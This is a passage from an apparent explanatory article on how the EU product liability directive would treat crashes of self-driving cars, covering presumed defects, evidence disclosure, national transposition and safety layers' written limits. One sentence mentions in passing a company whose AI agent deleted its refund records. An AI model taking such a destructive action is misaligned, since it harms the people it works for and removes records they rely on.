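| The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
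| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

If Molly's family showed that the car drove into her on a crossing in daylight without slowing, a court might treat that as an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. It would also presume that the defect caused the harm, because being hit is a typical result of a car not stopping for pedestrians. If the company argued that the malfunction was not obvious, the family could rely on the presumption in the last row, because few families could prove a fault in a neural network even if they had its weights. They would still have to show that a defect was likely.

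The family would not have to identify the faulty component either. The carmaker is liable for defective parts it built into the car, and if several companies are liable, the family can claim the full amount from any of them. Another person's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the carmaker owes the victim, although the carmaker may be able to recover some of it from others. In a case like Benavides, a driver's inattention would therefore not reduce the carmaker's liability to the people the car hit.

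The company needs its own evidence to rebut any of these presumptions. A record showing that the car braked as hard as it could from the moment Molly was detectable would be a strong answer. Presumptions may therefore give carmakers a reason to keep good records and fit readable layers, instead of making either unnecessary.

However, the disclosure rule covers only evidence that the company has, and does not itself require the company to record anything. If a carmaker never stored the camera images, or deleted them before the claim, it would have nothing to disclose, and a court would have to decide whether the presumption still applied. If the company has the data but fails to produce it, the rule's text makes no exception for an honest mistake. Tesla's explanation that it could not find the snapshot therefore might not have prevented the presumption if these rules had governed the case.

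A carmaker could also use the opacity of its network as a defence, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The family could reply that tests with children on crossings would have shown this defect without anyone having to read the weights. Countries may restrict this defence, and according to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it.

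National differences affect the other rules too. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three that had finished and five that had shown no public sign of starting. The draft laws of Finland and Sweden appeared to require less than "excessive" difficulty. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December.

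All this helps a victim get compensation without helping an engineer find the fault. A court could presume that the car was defective and order the company to pay while the same network went on driving other cars. The directive protects only natural persons and excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes, so the company whose agent deleted its refund records could not claim under it.

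### Whether a written limit helps the claimant

How much a safety layer's written limit helps a claimant depends on who wrote it. If a regulator adopted the following distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as law, a car that had to keep 34.1 m from the vehicle ahead and kept only 25 m would have broken a mandatory requirement. The victim of a resulting rear-end collision could show this from the gap and the two vehicles' speeds, and the court would presume a defect. The following-distance rule would not help Molly, because it isn't meant to protect people on crossings.

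A limit that a company sets for itself does not trigger that presumption. A court can still consider the limit when deciding how much safety people were entitled to expect, because the product's design and presentation both count. The European Union's directive also requires courts to consider any failure by a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" to fulfil that purpose. That description fits a safety layer well if the layer is a product in its own right. If a company sold a layer to stop cars hitting walls, and a car hit a wall because the layer failed to detect it, the claimant could simply argue that the layer had not fulfilled its purpose, without bringing the network into the argument.

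Replay gives the claimant a weaker standard to judge the software against. Investigators could replay the crash with the company's latest software and find that the new version brakes in time, as Uber's did. But under the directive, a better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

A written limit can also help the company. If the log shows that the car stayed within its limit throughout, the company will argue that the car behaved as designed. That is not a complete defence, because the limit may have been too lax or may have covered the wrong hazard. The directive exempts a manufacturer only when obeying the law caused the defect, and obeying the company's own rule doesn't count. The claimant might also lose the presumption that depends on excessive difficulty, if a court decides that a clear log makes the case easy enough to prove.

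Companies might conclude that writing down as little as possible is safer. A car with no layer has no written limit to break, so the dispute is then about whether it should have had a layer. That argument is already part of the Benavides appeal. In *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, the Chamber and three other business groups support Tesla, and the Chamber says it wants to stop courts from imposing a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". If the court accepts that position, a carmaker might be able to defend leaving out a safety feature by pointing out that its competitors' cars don't have it either.
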